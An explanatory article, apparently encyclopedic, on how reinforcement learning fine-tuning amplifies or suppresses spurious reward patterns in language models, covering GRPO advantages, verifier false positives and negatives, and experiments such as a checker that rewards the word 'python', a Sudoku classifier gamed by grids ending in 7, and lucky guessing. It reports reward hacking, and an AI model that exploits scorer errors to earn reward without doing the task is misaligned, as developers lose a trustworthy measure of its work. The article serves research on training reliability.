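# How spurious reward patterns get amplified or suppressed in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

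## What is a spurious reward pattern?

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a late stage of training, a language model that can already predict text writes answers to questions. A program or a second model scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some of the scores are wrong. A spurious reward pattern is a feature of an answer, such as a word, a stock phrase or a way of laying out the work, that changes the score without changing whether the answer is correct. Training can spread such a feature through nearly everything the model writes, or eliminate it.

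In a simple example from ETH Zurich, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, and a checker compared the boxed number with the correct one, here 79.637. In one version, the researchers deliberately made the checker also give full marks to any answer containing the word "python", even if the boxed number was wrong. One answer from that run contained Python-like code, a made-up output and a boxed result of −33.054, and it received the same mark as a correct solution. During training, answers of this kind took over and accuracy fell almost to zero.

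### From a question to an update

Each training step begins with a batch of questions. The software samples several answers to each question from the current model. Each sampled answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for the same question form a group. Egashira and colleagues used 64 questions per step and four rollouts per question. A verifier, the program or model that scores answers during training, gives each rollout a reward, which is either 1 or 0 in these experiments. The software then compares each reward with the group's average to give the rollout an advantage, which is positive if the reward is above average and negative if it is below. The update makes the text of rollouts with positive advantage more probable and the text of those with negative advantage less probable. The next batch of rollouts is sampled from the updated model.

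Because the model generates its own training data, small changes can compound. A word that becomes slightly more common after one update appears in more rollouts at the next, where it has more chances to be rewarded.

When the verifier checks answers against something fixed, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one family of open models was trained. Its version of RLVR keeps the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For school mathematics problems, the function extracted the final number from the answer and compared it with the key. For instructions such as formatting constraints, it checked whether the answer obeyed them.

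A reward model, by contrast, is a neural network that learns from examples to predict which of two answers someone would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one that scored helpfulness. To train it, DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 pairs of answers, had an earlier language model judge each pair four times, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. The company also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the data, since otherwise the network might have learned to favor longer answers. A reward model's score is a learned estimate, so any feature that happened to correlate with preference in the examples can affect it.

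DeepSeek-AI used rule-based rewards instead of reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen reward models exploited in large-scale training. For the same reason, it trained on preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

### The advantage in GRPO

The usual way to turn rewards into advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The standard algorithm before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. For a rollout with reward r,

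A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The choice of algorithm is separate from the choice of scorer. *DeepSeekMath* paired GRPO with a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* paired verifiable rewards with PPO.

Take a group of four in which one answer is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The population standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. The rewarded rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each of the other three has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero, as they always do. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by three instead of four inside the square root, gets +1.5 and −0.5. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

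If k of G rollouts earn a reward, each of those k has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), so rarer successes get larger advantages. A single rewarded rollout in a group of 16, the group size in *DeepSeek-R1*, has an advantage of about +3.87. This is the largest advantage the formula can give in a group of that size, and a rollout gets it even if it did not deserve the reward.

If all four rollouts have the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A group that is all right or all wrong therefore contributes nothing to the update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove more generally that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update on a question equals the group's standard deviation times the difference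 between the average direction that favours the rewarded rollouts and the average direction that favours the rest. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for one success in four, and zero when all the rewards are the same.

Unanimous groups are common. A model with a 20% chance of solving each question, roughly the average rate at which the models of Egashira and colleagues started, would produce a unanimous group of four about 41% of the time. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight, using a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. An accurate verifier would give no signal in these groups, so any signal comes from the verifier's errors.

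### When the score is wrong

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a correct answer that it fails to reward. Both definitions require a standard of correctness, so researchers imagine an oracle verifier that is always right. Decimal arithmetic has a real oracle, which is a large part of its appeal for controlled experiments, but for most tasks an oracle is impractical or does not exist. The standard also depends on what the designer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, that a correct result reached through invalid steps counts as a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but as a success if the designer wanted only the result.

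A checker's individual errors can sometimes be proved without an oracle. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, rewrites an answer in a way that provably keeps its meaning, so a checker that rejects the rewrite has certainly produced a false negative. The audit also uses rewrites that change the meaning, which expose a false positive if the checker accepts them.

The faulty arithmetic checker changes the advantages when, for example, one of four rollouts is correct and one of the three wrong ones contains "python".

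| Rollout | Oracle's reward | Advantage | Faulty checker's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, contains "python" | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The wrong rollout with "python" now gets the same reward as the correct one instead of a mild penalty, and the correct one has lost about two fifths of its advantage. On a harder question, where no rollout is correct, the same wrong answer would be the only one rewarded, with an advantage of +1.73. Once every rollout contains the word, all rewards are 1 and all advantages are zero, so training no longer favors a correct sum over an incorrect one.

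The algorithm optimizes the verifier reward, which is the average score the training verifier gives. The oracle reward is the average score the oracle verifier would give the same answers. If 20 of 100 rollouts are correct and ten of the wrong ones contain "python", the oracle reward is 0.20 and the verifier reward is 0.30, because the verifier also rewards the ten false positives. Any false negatives would lower the verifier reward. If all 100 rollouts later contain the word and only one is correct, the verifier reward is 1.00 and the oracle reward is 0.01, but a developer who sees only the verifier reward would conclude that training went perfectly.

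### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if, among answers that are all correct or all wrong, its probability does not depend on the text. The standard way to simulate random errors is to flip rewards with a set probability, so every wrong answer has, for example, a 20% chance of a reward, whatever words it contains. A systematic error depends on a feature of the question or the answer. The planted fault is systematic, and its trigger, the recognisable pattern in an answer that makes the verifier err, is the word "python".

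A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic reward error because the text it writes affects how likely the error is. If wrong answers containing "python" always receive a reward of 1 and other wrong answers always receive 0, the updates consistently favour the word over many groups. A systematic false negative can instead teach the model to avoid a pattern. If a verifier rejects correct answers that use certain formatting, correct answers without it receive higher rewards, and the model can stop using that formatting, as Egashira and colleagues observed when they deliberately introduced this fault.

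When reward errors are random, a wrong answer can still receive a positive advantage in its group, and that update strengthens whatever the answer contained. But in other groups, wrong answers with the same contents are rewarded at the same rate as wrong answers without them. No kind of wrong answer has a higher expected reward than any other, so the model doesn't learn to favor one.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward. Under random flipping at 20%, it stays at 20% throughout training, although the number of false positives may fall as the model improves and gives fewer wrong answers. Under the "python" fault, the rate is the fraction of wrong answers that contain the word. In the example with 100 rollouts, it rises from 12.5% (ten out of 80) to 100%, even though the verifier has not changed. For errors of this kind, a verifier's error rate measured before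 training therefore reflects how the model behaves at that point.

Some systematic errors give the model nothing to exploit. If a verifier fails every answer to one class of questions, the error depends only on the question, and the model can't avoid it by changing its answer. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The feature that triggers the error may be less visible than a planted word. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines incorrect programs that pass incomplete software tests. These programs look like honest attempts and have no surface feature that marks them as wrong.

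### Reward hacking

Spurious reward patterns are part of a larger subject, reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) formally defines it as occurring when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper also shows that, across all possible probabilistic behaviours, a stand-in can be guaranteed safe only if it or the true reward is constant. Reward hacking doesn't require intent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on its evaluator's mistakes, even if the optimiser has no representation of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the amplification of surface features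 from deeper exploits such as tampering with the tests. Spurious patterns of the "python" kind fall mostly in the first group. A programmatic checker can still contain a bad rule, so RLVR is not immune to reward hacking, although the survey notes that people often assume it is robust because its signals are objective and programmatic.

### Which patterns grow

Not every rewarded word spreads and ruins the model the way "python" did. In the same set of experiments, Egashira and colleagues planted "Certainly" as the trigger, and the word spread but the model kept most of its arithmetic ability. Certain other triggers died out although the checker rewarded them every time. The researchers connect these differences to how common a pattern is at the start and to its conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing it tend to score better or worse than their group on the oracle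 reward. So for any spurious pattern, we need to explain both whether training makes it more or less frequent and what happens to the oracle reward meanwhile.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning contributes to the mistakes it rewards. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) sorts the literature into two accounts. In the first, the model already makes these mistakes before reinforcement learning. The paper cites the leaky-test study as support, since its results suggest that the untrained model was writing the same wrong programs. In the second, reinforcement learning amplifies the mistakes, and the paper cites the planted-trigger experiments. If mistakes are mostly inherited, a developer can roughly predict them by sampling the model before training and counting the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If training amplifies them, a pattern found in one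 answer out of twenty may end up in all of them or in none, and the count alone doesn't predict which.

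## How does a reward for a whole answer strengthen particular words?

The checker that gave full marks to any answer containing "python" returned one number per answer. That number did not indicate which words had produced it, and the training software was not programmed to look for "python". The word spread because of how the software turns a single score into changes in the model's parameters.

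### One advantage for every token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one of them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. For each term the software computes a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more probable. It then multiplies every gradient by the advantage of the whole answer:

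update ∝ A × (gradient for token 1 + gradient for token 2 + … + gradient for the last token).

Many versions also divide by the answer's length, which makes each token's share smaller in a long answer but keeps the shares equal. In the earlier group of four, the wrong answer containing "python" had an advantage of +1.00, so the update made "python" more probable and reinforced every other token in the answer with the same weight, including the commas and the wrong result. Similarly, a negative advantage makes an answer's sensible steps less probable along with the rest.

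Correct answers can also contain mistakes that get rewarded. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, had a language model mark local mistakes, such as slips that a later step repaired, inside answers with positive advantages. Across the first 50 updates of a small Qwen model, they counted between 1,942 and 3,119 mistaken tokens per checkpoint, each of which received the same credit as the sound reasoning around it. The counts don't show that this credit made the mistakes persist, since the model might have kept making them anyway. For a cleaner test, the researchers used an artificial decision problem where the good steps were known in advance, and compared a shared advantage with a separate reward for each step. Separate rewards did better in every setting, and the gap widened with longer sequences, scarcer good actions and smaller groups.

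Even when every token in an answer gets the same credit, the update affects some tokens more than others. The model gives each possible token a raw score, or logit, before it computes probabilities. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), the update pushes the logit of a sampled token with probability π by roughly A × (1 − π), where A is the advantage, and pushes every other token's logit the opposite way in proportion to its probability. With an advantage of +1, a sampled token that had a 5% chance gets a push of 0.95, while one that had a 95% chance gets a push of 0.05.

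Measurements show that improbable tokens dominate the gradient. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was 409% as large as the full gradient, compared with 50% for tokens above 0.8. A part can be larger than the whole here because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same tendency for gradients inside the network. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that leaving these improbable tokens out of training made the model worse. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that a variant of GRPO also overrode some of the starting model's confident predictions.

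A word like "python" is unlikely in the middle of a decimal sum, so each rewarded appearance strengthens it a lot. But it rarely appears, which limits how often this happens.

### What cancels and what remains

Most accidental credit doesn't last. Suppose that half of all answers contain "therefore" and that the word has nothing to do with the reward. It appears in both good and bad answers, so the positive and negative advantages offset each other. With 64 questions and four rollouts each, about 128 answers contain the word at each step. If every group has a mixture of rewards, the average advantage of these answers is typically about 0.06 above or below zero. Over 100 steps, these deviations mostly cancel, leaving a net push of about 0.6. A pattern whose answers have an average advantage of 0.5 accumulates a push of 50 over the same period.

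The exact relation is easiest to see in an idealised model with one question. Let p(y) be the probability of each possible answer y, and suppose that a small update multiplies it by 1 + ηA(y), where η is a small step size. Advantages average zero over the answers the model would give, so the new probabilities still add up to one. The frequency f of a pattern is the total probability of the answers that contain it. Adding up the changes for those answers gives

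change in f = η × f × Ā,

where Ā is the average training advantage of the answers with the pattern. A pattern grows if its answers score above average and shrinks if they score below.

The product f × Ā is also the covariance between an answer's advantage and a label that is 1 if the answer contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. A covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Here the first term is f × Ā, and the second is zero because the average advantage is zero. Biologists have long used the same relation. *The Price equation program* (2018) states that natural selection changes the average of a trait by the trait's covariance with fitness. If the trait is 1 for members of a type and 0 for everything else, its average is the frequency of that type. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also treats GRPO as natural selection among kinds of answers.

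The earlier example of 100 rollouts supplies the numbers, if they all answer one question and no correct answer contains "python". The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.458 around the faulty checker's average of 0.30, and 0.40 around the oracle's 0.20. A step size of 0.1 gives these results:

| Answers | Share before | Advantage, faulty checker | Share after | Advantage, oracle | Share after |
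|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | +1.53 | 23.1% | +2.00 | 24.0% |
| Wrong, with "python" | 10% | +1.53 | 11.5% | −0.50 | 9.5% |
| Wrong, without it | 70% | −0.65 | 65.4% | −0.50 | 66.5% |

The word "python" becomes more common under the faulty verifier but would become less common under the oracle. The advantage that drives f always comes from the verifier used in training, including its errors. The oracle's value of −0.50 is the conditional advantage C(t) of "python". Training never uses this value, but it is relevant to how accuracy changes as the word spreads.

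A pattern can also grow under a perfect verifier even if it doesn't help the model answer correctly. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, perhaps because the model tends to use it on its more careful attempts. If 20% of answers are correct, the phrase appears in 14% of all answers, and those answers have an average oracle advantage of +0.57. One step of the same size raises the phrase's frequency to 14.8%. The update depends on the covariance between the phrase's presence and the advantage, which is the same whether the phrase helps produce correct answers or only tends to appear in them.

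Real training changes parameters rather than probabilities, so the idealised rule is only approximate. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient steps on logits don't quite reproduce it. Natural gradient steps do; these rescale each move by its effect on the probabilities. The difference matters most for rare patterns. Because advantages average zero, the idealised rule can also be written as

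change in f = η × f(1 − f) × (average advantage with the pattern − average advantage without it).

Rad and colleagues work out the two-way case for plain logit updates, where the factor f(1 − f) appears squared. Squaring it makes growth four times slower at a frequency of 50% and about a hundred times slower at 1%, but doesn't change the direction.

### How a pattern passes from one question to another

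In the table, correct answers and "python" answers both grow by 15%. If this continued until every answer earned a reward, accuracy would rise from 20% to 67%, and the remaining third of answers would contain "python". In the real run, accuracy fell almost to zero, so the single-question model leaves out something important.

Li and colleagues examine one possible explanation, which is that a language model uses the same parameters for every question. An update that makes "python" more probable in one arithmetic problem also makes it more probable in the next, because the word and its context are nearly the same. Learning to write 79.637 for one problem does little to help the model choose the right digits for another, except by improving whatever arithmetic skill the two share. Examples throughout the training set can therefore all reinforce a trick that works on every question.

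The paper uses a known formula to make this precise. The rate at which the log-probability of answer y to question x changes is an average, over all questions x′, of

Cov(reward of an answer to x′, overlap between its gradient and the gradient of y).

The overlap measures how much a training update on one answer also changes the probability of the other. Training on questions whose verifier accepts a given wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all questions, while training on questions whose verifier rejects it makes it less likely on all of them, because the answer has a negative advantage there. If each question had its own parameters, the overlap between different questions would be zero, and training on one would not affect the others.

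To test the idea, the researchers trained a tiny network of 101,706 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong two-digit string. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong string while keeping the verifier's error rate constant. Before training, the wrong string accounted for 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers, averaged over questions. When each question had its own wrong string, training cut this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one string, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%.

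The ten runs behind that 16.0% average ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, and the median run finished below its starting point. With GRPO and groups of eight, the shared string gained 66 percentage points on average, while the separate strings still declined. When every question had its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing the string no longer mattered, and accuracy with a fully shared string stayed at 95.9%. That comparison isolates shared parameters as a cause, but the figures don't transfer to large models because the answers were only two tokens long and the direction of the effect for separate strings depended on the step size.

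OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in large models, tracing increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. The company compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, which estimates the gap in the formula above. The reward favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI applied it only to prompts that asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. Shared parameters are a natural explanation, but the words could also spread through later supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples used for that training.

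### Flaws that a reward model learns

The planted "python" rule is a line of code, but earlier experiments showed that a trained scorer can learn a comparable rule from a few bad examples. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) turned Sudoku into a writing task, where a small model received the start of a grid and had to write the rest. The scorer was a classifier trained on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Five hundred of the grids labelled valid were actually invalid, and they were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

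The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8 and the share of outputs ending in 7 stayed around 85%, but fewer than 15% of outputs were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time.

As with "python", the classifier's high test accuracy gave no protection, because grids ending in 7 were very rare in the test set but training made them most of what the classifier had to score.

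Spurious patterns can be rewarded even without mislabelled data. In a second experiment, every label was correct, but 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among their last nine, so a lack of repetition there was enough to predict validity. The model learned to avoid repetition at the end. Early in training, 92.8% of its outputs without repetition were still wrong, and they earned an average reward of 0.983.

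Pang and colleagues also trained a Chinese-to-English translation model with a scorer that judged each word separately. The scorer gave "..." a score close to the maximum, and more than three quarters of translations came to contain it. Rewarding words individually avoids strengthening words that merely appear in a high-scoring answer, but it doesn't help if the score for the word itself is wrong.

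Several features often correlate with high reward, and the covariance alone doesn't determine which of them the network will use. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, studied this in GPT-2, a small early language model. In one task, the prompt contained a film rating, and the reward favoured positive text if the rating was above six out of ten and negative text otherwise. The word "review" appeared in the same prompts as the high ratings, so the model could earn the reward by using either feature. They estimated how easy each feature was to extract from the model's internal representations, and found that training tended to make the model rely on the easier one.

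Counterexamples, in which the misleading feature appeared without the real one, weakened the habit. The number needed depended on the real feature: 1% of the training prompts was enough when it was easy to detect, but the rating task took 5%, and a task that depended on counting spaces took 50%. These features were in the prompt rather than in the answer, where "python" appears, and each experiment had only one misleading feature. The result therefore supports a narrower point, that two features with equal covariance may not be equally likely to become habits.

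### Lucky guesses

A verifier can mark answers correctly and still reward guessing. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, consider four-option multiple-choice questions, where random guessing is right a quarter of the time. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, it gets the maximum advantage of +3.87, even if the model guessed. GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, hardly reduces this weight.

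The rule for f suggests when guessing becomes a habit. If all 16 rollouts guess and one is right, that one has an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen have −0.26 each, for a total of zero. The update favours the option that happened to be right, but guessing itself becomes more or less common only when some rollouts do something else. Suppose half the rollouts reason and are right 60% of the time, while the other half guess and are right 25% of the time. Guesses then have an average advantage of about −0.35 and become rarer. On a harder question, where reasoning succeeds only 10% of the time, guesses average about +0.20 and become more common. Guessing is therefore most likely to become a habit on questions that the model can't yet solve.

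Wang and colleagues argue that the problem reaches beyond multiple choice, because about 56% of the questions in a standard mathematics training set have short answers from a limited range, such as small whole numbers. According to their table, however, a random guess would be right on only about 5% of the questions with the smallest whole-number answers and roughly 1.5% of the whole set. A model guesses better than random, so the real rate may be higher, but it is still far below the 25% chance of guessing correctly among four choices.

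Their remedy gives every correct rollout the same positive advantage, however rare success is in its group. For a model with half a billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on four tests with small answer sets from 38.5% under GRPO to 43.1%, while accuracy on four tests with open answers barely changed. This is what one would expect if guessing were the problem, but DAPO, the best of the other GRPO variants tested, reached 42.8% on the tests with small answer sets, so the gain can't be attributed to guessing alone.

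### Text that does no work

If a phrase's presence does not covary with the reward, training is not expected to make the phrase more or less common. A phrase that once accompanied success can also persist after it stops being useful. Once nearly every answer is correct, advantages are close to zero and the phrase stays at the frequency it has reached. Some researchers call these leftover phrases vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function.

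Some direct evidence for text of this kind comes from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), which cut the models' written reasoning short and compared the answers. On some tasks the answers stayed essentially the same, although training had improved accuracy. The reasoning on those tasks appeared to be an explanation after the fact or a by-product of training.

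*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that small models trained on school mathematics wrote more and more nonsense between readable steps when sampled at a very high temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more common. Their accuracy held steady or rose. One calculation about the price of a phone was correct throughout, so the reward for its answer also reinforced the strings of programming terms and foreign characters scattered through it.

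Chance doesn't explain all of the odd tokens, because several of them, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent runs. Unrelated accidents should have produced different tokens in each run. Some runs also included a bonus for unpredictable text, which directly rewards nonsense, but the models still produced some nonsense in a longer run without the bonus.

Text that looks useless may still contribute to the answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* studied larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, which often drifted into unreadable reasoning before giving a clear final answer. Cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts were useful. The paper considers several explanations for them, including vestigial tokens, hidden encoding and other artefacts of training.

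## When does a wrong reward only slow learning, and when does it create a habit?

Random errors are the simpler case. Because they don't depend on the text, two numbers describe the verifier completely: the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct answers that earn a reward, and its counterpart for wrong answers, the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference between them is Youden's index:

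J = TPR − FPR.

A verifier that is always right has J = 1. One that rewards answers at random, or rewards every answer, has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

### What J predicts

The average reward of correct answers is the TPR, and that of wrong answers is the FPR. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. For large groups, therefore,

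average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ.

Rad and colleagues derive this gap and combine it with their natural-selection model of GRPO. If J is above zero, correct answers have the higher advantage and accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is zero, the gap disappears and accuracy drifts. If J is below zero, wrong answers have the higher advantage and accuracy falls towards zero. This doesn't apply to questions that the model always or never answers correctly, because training then has no mix of correct and wrong answers to select from.

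A verifier that rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the average reward is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.30, and the standard deviation is 0.458. Correct answers then have an average advantage of +0.87 and wrong answers −0.22, a gap of 0.50 / 0.458 = 1.09. With a verifier that made no errors, the gap would be 2.50. The model still learns to favor correct answers, but at about 44% of the normal speed.

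The faulty "python" checker in the earlier example of 100 rollouts also gave an average reward of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.458, so a developer who watched only the average reward could not tell it from the verifier with random errors. But the faulty checker gave wrong answers containing "python" an advantage of +1.53, while under random errors the same answers average −0.22, like all other wrong answers.

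Random errors weaken the push on every pattern by the same factor. When errors don't depend on the text, the average training advantage of the answers containing a pattern t is

J × (σ* / σ) × C(t),

where σ* is the standard deviation of the oracle's rewards and C(t) is the pattern's conditional advantage. In the example the factor in front of C(t) is 0.44. The stock phrase from the previous section, which had an advantage of +0.57 under an accurate verifier, would have +0.25 here. As long as J is positive, patterns that accurate rewards would spread still spread, and patterns that accurate rewards would drive out still decline, only more slowly. On average, random errors create no habit that accurate rewards would not also create.

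Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate", and estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. By their own formulas, this estimate fits the middle of training better than the end. With an accurate verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the verifier also makes random false negatives, the share shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so cutting the remaining errors to a quarter means multiplying the total number of steps by four instead of two. This happens because the advantage has σ in its denominator. When nearly every answer is correct and the verifier is accurate, σ is small, and a rare wrong answer gets a large negative advantage. Random rejections of correct answers keep σ large, so the wrong answer is penalised less. A run with a fixed number of steps can therefore end with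 lower accuracy even if the noise would not matter after unlimited training.

### Where the prediction holds and where it fails

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupting the rewards at chosen rates. As predicted, accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the noisy runs did not catch up to training with accurate rewards within their two passes through the data. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared to 20.8 with accurate rewards.

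The expression J / σ can account for the difference between 16.0 and 14.6. Suppose 15% of answers are correct. J / σ is 0.85 for a verifier with 60% false negatives and 10% false positives, but 0.63 if the two rates are swapped, although J is 0.3 in both cases. False positives do more damage while most answers are wrong because there are more wrong answers to reward by mistake. Once most answers are correct, false negatives do more damage for the same reason.

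In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and reversed the rewards for all rollouts of randomly chosen questions. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, J averages only 0.2, yet the model reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero. Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from accurate rewards and tolerated noise poorly. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed at 30% reversals, although J was still 0.4.

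Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all answers to a question together because they expected errors on individual answers to matter less. In Plesner's experiments with software tests, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, errors on individual answers mattered more. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, whereas reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be due to groups in which every rollout deserves the same reward. If every rollout is wrong, reversing all the rewards still produces no update, but reversing only one gives that wrong answer the largest possible advantage.

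Training settings also matter. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri in which random reversals lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under such a penalty, training settles at a balance that depends on J, so more steps might not close the gap. Part of the drop may also come from the absence of clipping, since restoring it raised the noisy result by about 6 points in a short test.

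Errors that depend on an answer's format can lower a model's accuracy even when J is positive for every format. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) set the false-positive rate at 20% for all formats. They set the false-negative rate at 5% for some formats (J = 0.75) and 45% for riskier ones, such as decimals or a missing box (J = 0.35). Training lowered a small Qwen model's average on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. Reweighting the same faulty rewards to account for the false-negative rate raised the average to 31.9%. The rewards therefore still contained enough information to learn from, but the ordinary update used it poorly.

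J. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answer keys that earlier researchers had built from a model's own mistakes, and found that 16.4% of them were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. On MATH-500, it scored 9 points below the model trained on clean keys and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Training on random keys, such as arbitrary whole numbers, pushed accuracy below the starting model's.

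If the key is wrong, no correct answer earns a reward, so J cannot be above zero on that question. J is lowest when the model often gives the wrong answer in the key, which happens more when the keys are the model's own mistakes than when they are random numbers. The model trained on its own mistakes still improved on its starting single-attempt accuracy, even though J alone would predict more harm from those keys than from random numbers. One reason may be that training on its own mistakes also rewarded useful habits, such as finishing the problem and boxing the result, while the model earned almost no rewards with random numbers.

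### An experiment with planted errors

In the studies of random noise, the model could not change the verifier's error rates by changing what it wrote. Egashira and colleagues studied errors that the model could trigger or avoid. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on decimal sums from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates unlimited practice problems with checkable answers. Each sum had three to six terms, and they adjusted the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that gave slightly better results. Each of the 32,000 questions appeared only once, so accuracy on the training rollouts also measured performance on new problems.

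The researchers changed the verifier in one way at a time. For random noise, it accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones with 20% or 50% probability. For systematic false negatives, it rejected correct answers that contained "\[", the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. In another run, it rejected correct answers that lacked this code. A more extreme version rejected every correct answer written in English. For systematic false positives, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word, or any number close enough to the correct one.

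To compare the outcomes, the researchers plotted the oracle reward over training and looked at how it departed from the curve of the clean run:

- In a **delay**, the oracle reward stays below the clean curve for much of training but ends near the same level.
- In a **plateau**, it rises and then settles clearly below the clean level.
- In a **collapse**, it falls during training, usually to a very low level.

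After training, the researchers gave each model 500 new sums and sampled 16 answers to each. The table shows pass@1, the percentage of these answers that were correct.

| Verifier's error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
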